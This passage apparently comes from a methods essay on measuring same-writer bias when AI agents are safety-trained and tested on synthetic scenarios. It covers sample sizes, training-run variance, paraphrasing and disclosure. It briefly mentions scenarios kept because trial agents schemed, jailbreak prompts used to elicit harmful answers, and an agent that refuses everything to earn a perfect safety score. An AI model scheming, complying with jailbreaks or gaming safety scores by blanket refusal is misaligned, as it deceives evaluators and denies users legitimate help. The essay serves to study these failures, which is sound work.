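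People who don't know which model wrote a scenario should check its label and rate its difficulty. Five reviewers checked every record in *ATBench*. They changed only five of the safe or unsafe labels, but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk, in about a quarter of the unsafe records. A model asked for a data-loss scenario may therefore write one about something else, and the scenarios from different models would then no longer be matched by risk.

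Reviewers should also check that an agent can complete the task, since an agent that stops because a task is impossible may look cautious. When people rated 40 of Ruan and colleagues' scenarios from 1 to 4, the settings averaged 3.83 for plausibility, but the tasks averaged only 2.70 for solvability.

Any filter has to be the same for every writer. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, experts removed scenarios they considered too simple. That is reasonable if the reviewers apply one standard and report how many of each writer's scenarios they removed. Filtering by how agents behave is riskier because it can make some writers' tests harder than others. Ruan and colleagues, for example, kept a scenario only if at least one trial agent schemed in it. A developer who needs such a filter should run the same trial agents on every writer's scenarios, and choose agents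 unrelated to the writers.

Geva and colleagues' control replaces about 10% of A's training set with scenarios from B, which helps to show whether B's scenarios are unfamiliar to the agent or just hard. Another copy of the agent should train on the same number of scenarios from a third writer, C. If B's examples raise the score on B's test more than C's do, the likely reason is familiarity with B, and not just more varied training.

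Harmless tasks show whether an agent refuses because of a writer's style. They also reveal an agent that refuses everything, which would get a perfect safety score on every writer's risky scenarios and show no gap.

### Paraphrased tests and edited human scenarios

Having a second model paraphrase the existing test scenarios doesn't hold out the original writer, although it would take less work. Sun and colleagues' classifier could still identify the source of most paraphrased answers, and a paraphrased scenario keeps the original writer's choice of people, files and dangers.

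Paraphrasing also adds the second model's habits. Yuan and colleagues had models paraphrase human-written test questions and then take the test. A model's score on the questions it had paraphrased rose by about 2% in mathematics and 0.6% in language understanding, compared with the average of a set of reference models.

Human scenarios that a model has edited therefore need their own label. Labeling them as human may let a model's style into the test unnoticed, while labeling them as model-written hides the fact that a person chose the danger. Four labels would cover most cases: human only, human text edited by model X, model X working from a human outline, and model X only. When X has written training scenarios, only scenarios with the first label are safe to use in a held-out test.

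### How many scenarios the test needs

Suppose that safety scores are near 65% and that each cell of the table uses its own n scenarios. The variance of one cell is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the safety score as a fraction. The two-writer gap adds and subtracts four cells and divides by two, so its variance is four times that of one cell, divided by four. The standard error is therefore

√(p(1 − p)/n)

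With 50 scenarios per cell, as in *SafeAgent*'s test, this is √(0.65 × 0.35/50), or 6.7 points. An experiment of that size would detect a true 10-point gap only about one time in three.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models. Adapted to the gap, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/δ²

where δ is the gap to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

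| Design | Scenarios per cell for a 10-point gap | For a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two writers, separate scenarios for each agent | 180 | 715 |
| Two writers, both agents take the same tests (correlation 0.5) | 90 | 360 |
| Four writers, overall gap, separate scenarios | 60 | 240 |

The second row needs fewer scenarios because the tests are paired, meaning both agents face the same scenarios. An unusually hard scenario tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels in the difference between them. Pairing multiplies the variance of that difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' results. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives a half. A small pilot can provide an estimate of ρ for real agents.

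With more writers, the overall gap averages more cells, and for k writers its variance falls to p(1 − p)/(n(k − 1)). But comparing a single pair of writers still takes as many scenarios as before, and four writers make six pairs, so one pair may show a large gap by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for this across all the pairs, including those a researcher might leave out of a report. Naming the overall gap as the main result before running the experiment is simpler.

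Related scenarios don't count as independent. Jia and colleagues ran each of their 1,072 scenarios under two sets of instructions, so the 2,144 runs per agent were not all independent. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. In the writer table, every specification produces one result per cell, so a developer can calculate the gap for each specification and base the standard error on the variation among those gaps.

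Repeating the same scenarios helps less. Miller shows that if difficulty is evenly spread, a second attempt at each question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. The reduction is smaller still for agents that give nearly the same result on every attempt, as Zhou and colleagues' agents did.

### Why the training has to be repeated

More scenarios can't remove the variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the resulting models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 harmful requests. Some of that spread came from randomness in the answers. In another field, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote.

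The variation between training runs can also be small. *DACE* (2026) describes a safety-training method whose advantages were at least ten times the spread across three runs. But those advantages were large, and the variation that Fraser and colleagues saw could easily hide a same-writer gap of 5 or 10 points.

Fortunately, part of this variation cancels. If one run happens to produce an agent that is 4 points safer on every test, its whole row rises and the gap stays the same. Only variation in the difference between an agent's scores on A's and B's tests matters. If τ is the standard deviation of that difference from run to run, and the developer trains R agents per writer, the standard error of the two-writer gap is about

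√(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n + τ²/(2R))

If τ is 6 points (an invented figure) and the true gap is 10 points, one run per writer with 180 paired scenarios has about a 50% chance of detecting the gap. Adding scenarios could not raise this chance above about 65%, but five runs per writer would raise it to nearly 90% with the same 180 scenarios. Some of these runs should use a new batch of scenarios from the same writer.

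Researchers often skip this step because of its cost. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) bases most of its results on one trained model per condition because testing is much cheaper than retraining. *SHARD* (2026), which describes a safety-training method, uses new answers from the already trained models because retraining every model was too expensive, and it acknowledges that this is no substitute.

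The developer can also use the repeated runs to check the method on a case where the gap should be close to zero. To do this, they split A's scenarios at random into two halves, treat the halves as if they came from different writers, and calculate the gap between them. If this gap is often as large as the gap between A and B, the experiment hasn't shown a same-writer effect.

### Reading the results

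| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents score higher on their own writer's tests and refuse more of that writer's harmless tasks | The agents react to the writer's style | Balance risky and harmless tasks within each writer, then retrain |
| Agents score higher on their own writer's tests, but refusals of harmless tasks don't depend on the writer | The dangers are familiar, or the agents have learned a cue that appears only with danger | Have B write about A's dangers, and put A's usual cues in harmless tasks |
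| All agents score lower on one writer's tests | Those tests are harder | None needed, since the gap allows for this |
| One agent scores higher on every test | Its training set is better | Consider using that writer for training |
| Scores barely change between model writers but fall on human scenarios | The models share habits that people don't, or the human scenarios are harder | Add human scenarios to the training data and retest |
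| The gap changes with the judge, although the recorded actions are the same | The judge favours some text | Use a program to check the actions where possible |
| Nearly all scores are above 95% | The tests are too easy to show a gap | Write harder scenarios for every writer |

A gap near zero is informative only if the margin of error is small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, in which researchers decide in advance the largest difference they will ignore. If the true gap is zero, a developer needs about 780 scenarios per cell, without pairing, to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 5 points of zero. With 50 per cell, a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of up to 13 points.

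The gap measures only dependence on a particular writer, so the human test set is needed even when the gap is zero.

### A cheaper version for one dataset

A team that has one agent trained on one model's scenarios can start without any retraining:

1. Have an unrelated model, B, write risky and harmless test scenarios from the specifications used for A's test set.
2. Run the agent on both test sets, before and after its safety training.
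3. Subtract the gain on B's risky scenarios from the gain on A's.
4. Compare how often the trained agent refuses A's and B's harmless tasks.
5. Test the agent on about 50 human-written scenarios.

The untrained agent provides only a rough correction for difficulty, because a test that is hard for one agent may be easier for another, as Zhou and colleagues found. The comparison is also less precise than the full experiment because it uses four cells but doesn't divide the result by two. Detecting a 10-point effect without pairing therefore takes about 715 scenarios per cell. At ten cents each, 715 risky scenarios from B would cost about $72, not counting the time people spend checking them. Fifty human-written scenarios would cost $300 to $375 and would be enough to reveal a large drop but not a small one.

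If the agent gains much less on B's scenarios, the next step is to retrain it once with some of B's scenarios in place of A's. A team whose dataset already has scenarios labelled by writer, with several writers, can instead train on the scenarios from all but one writer, test on those from the writer left out, and repeat for each writer. The 400 scenarios from Ruan and colleagues, with writers from three developers, would suit a small trial.

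### Training on several writers as a remedy

If the gap is large, the obvious remedy is to train the agent on scenarios by several writers, so that no single style reliably indicates danger. Results from text detection support this. *Breaking the Generator Barrier* reports that detectors got better at recognising text from unfamiliar models when they were trained on text from more models.

The evidence on safety is less encouraging. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned two Llama models on answers to general questions, written either by a single Llama model or by four models from different developers. Training on several sources made the models better at predicting human-written text, so the mixed answers were a better substitute for human writing.

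Schaffelder and Gatt then used jailbreak prompts to count answers that were both harmful and well written. When the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on text from several source models, these answers became more common as the sources got larger. With a single source, they became less common when a medium-sized model replaced a small one. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that several large models may give conflicting signals about what to refuse. However, the single source was always a Llama model, so the comparison also reflects whether the training text came from the trained model's own family. The experiment also varied which models wrote the answers, whereas a safety developer could mix scenario writers and still take every safe response from one source.

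The developer can extend the writer table to test whether mixing writers helps. This means training one more agent on equal shares of A's, B's and C's scenarios, keeping the total size the same, and testing it on D's. If mixing helps, this agent should beat the average of the three agents trained on A, B or C alone. Each writer has to supply risky and harmless tasks in the same ratio, or a writer's style will hint at whether a task is risky. D also has to stay out of training so that the test comes from a writer the agent hasn't seen.

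Using several writers can also improve the test. Yuan and colleagues combined tests written by several models, had the models reword one another's questions, and used the models' answers to correct the answer keys. The average correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Because these steps were combined, it is unclear how much of the increase came from having more writers.

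### Should the best writer do everything?

Some developers may want the strongest available model to write all the scenarios, since a weaker one might produce unrealistic situations or miss subtle dangers. This is a fair concern, especially for tests, where poorly written scenarios could make an agent look safer than it is.

But a larger model isn't always a better writer of training data, as Cegin and colleagues' results showed. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a study of more than 1,000 trained models, also found that larger writers didn't guarantee better data. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), the models that rephrased text for training differed by up to 7 points in general accuracy, but the quality of the data they produced differed by less than 1 point. Both studies concern pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, where much of the writer's work is rewording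 existing text. Inventing a subtle danger may depend more on the writer's ability.

To find out which writer is best, a developer has to train agents on different writers' scenarios and compare them on some test. If each writer also writes the test for its own agent, the same-writer bonus makes each writer look better than it is. A fair choice therefore depends on the cells where the training and test writers differ, so the developer needs several test writers even to justify using one writer for training.

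Holding out the writer doesn't require worse training data. A developer can use the best writer for all the training scenarios and have other capable models and people write the much smaller test set. The developer can then use blind human checks to remove weak test scenarios.

### What a paper should disclose

Readers can judge a safety score more easily if they know which models did which jobs. Jia and colleagues list the jobs that GPT-5.4 did, so readers can see the overlap. Ruan and colleagues name their three writers, but their main results break down the scores by agent and by set-up, not by writer. A paper that trains or tests agents on synthetic scenarios should give:

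- the exact version, prompt and sampling settings of every model that wrote training or test scenarios, and any fine-tuning
- the models that served as agent, simulator, judge and source of safe responses, and any known family ties between them or with the writers
- what people wrote, edited or checked, and whether they knew who the writer was
- the number of risky and harmless scenarios by each writer, and which ones share a specification
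- the filtering rules, and how many scenarios each writer lost to them
- the number of training runs, and the results of each
- safety scores and refusal rates for every pair of training and test writers, including the cells where the writers match
- the result for each scenario, so that others can calculate paired comparisons
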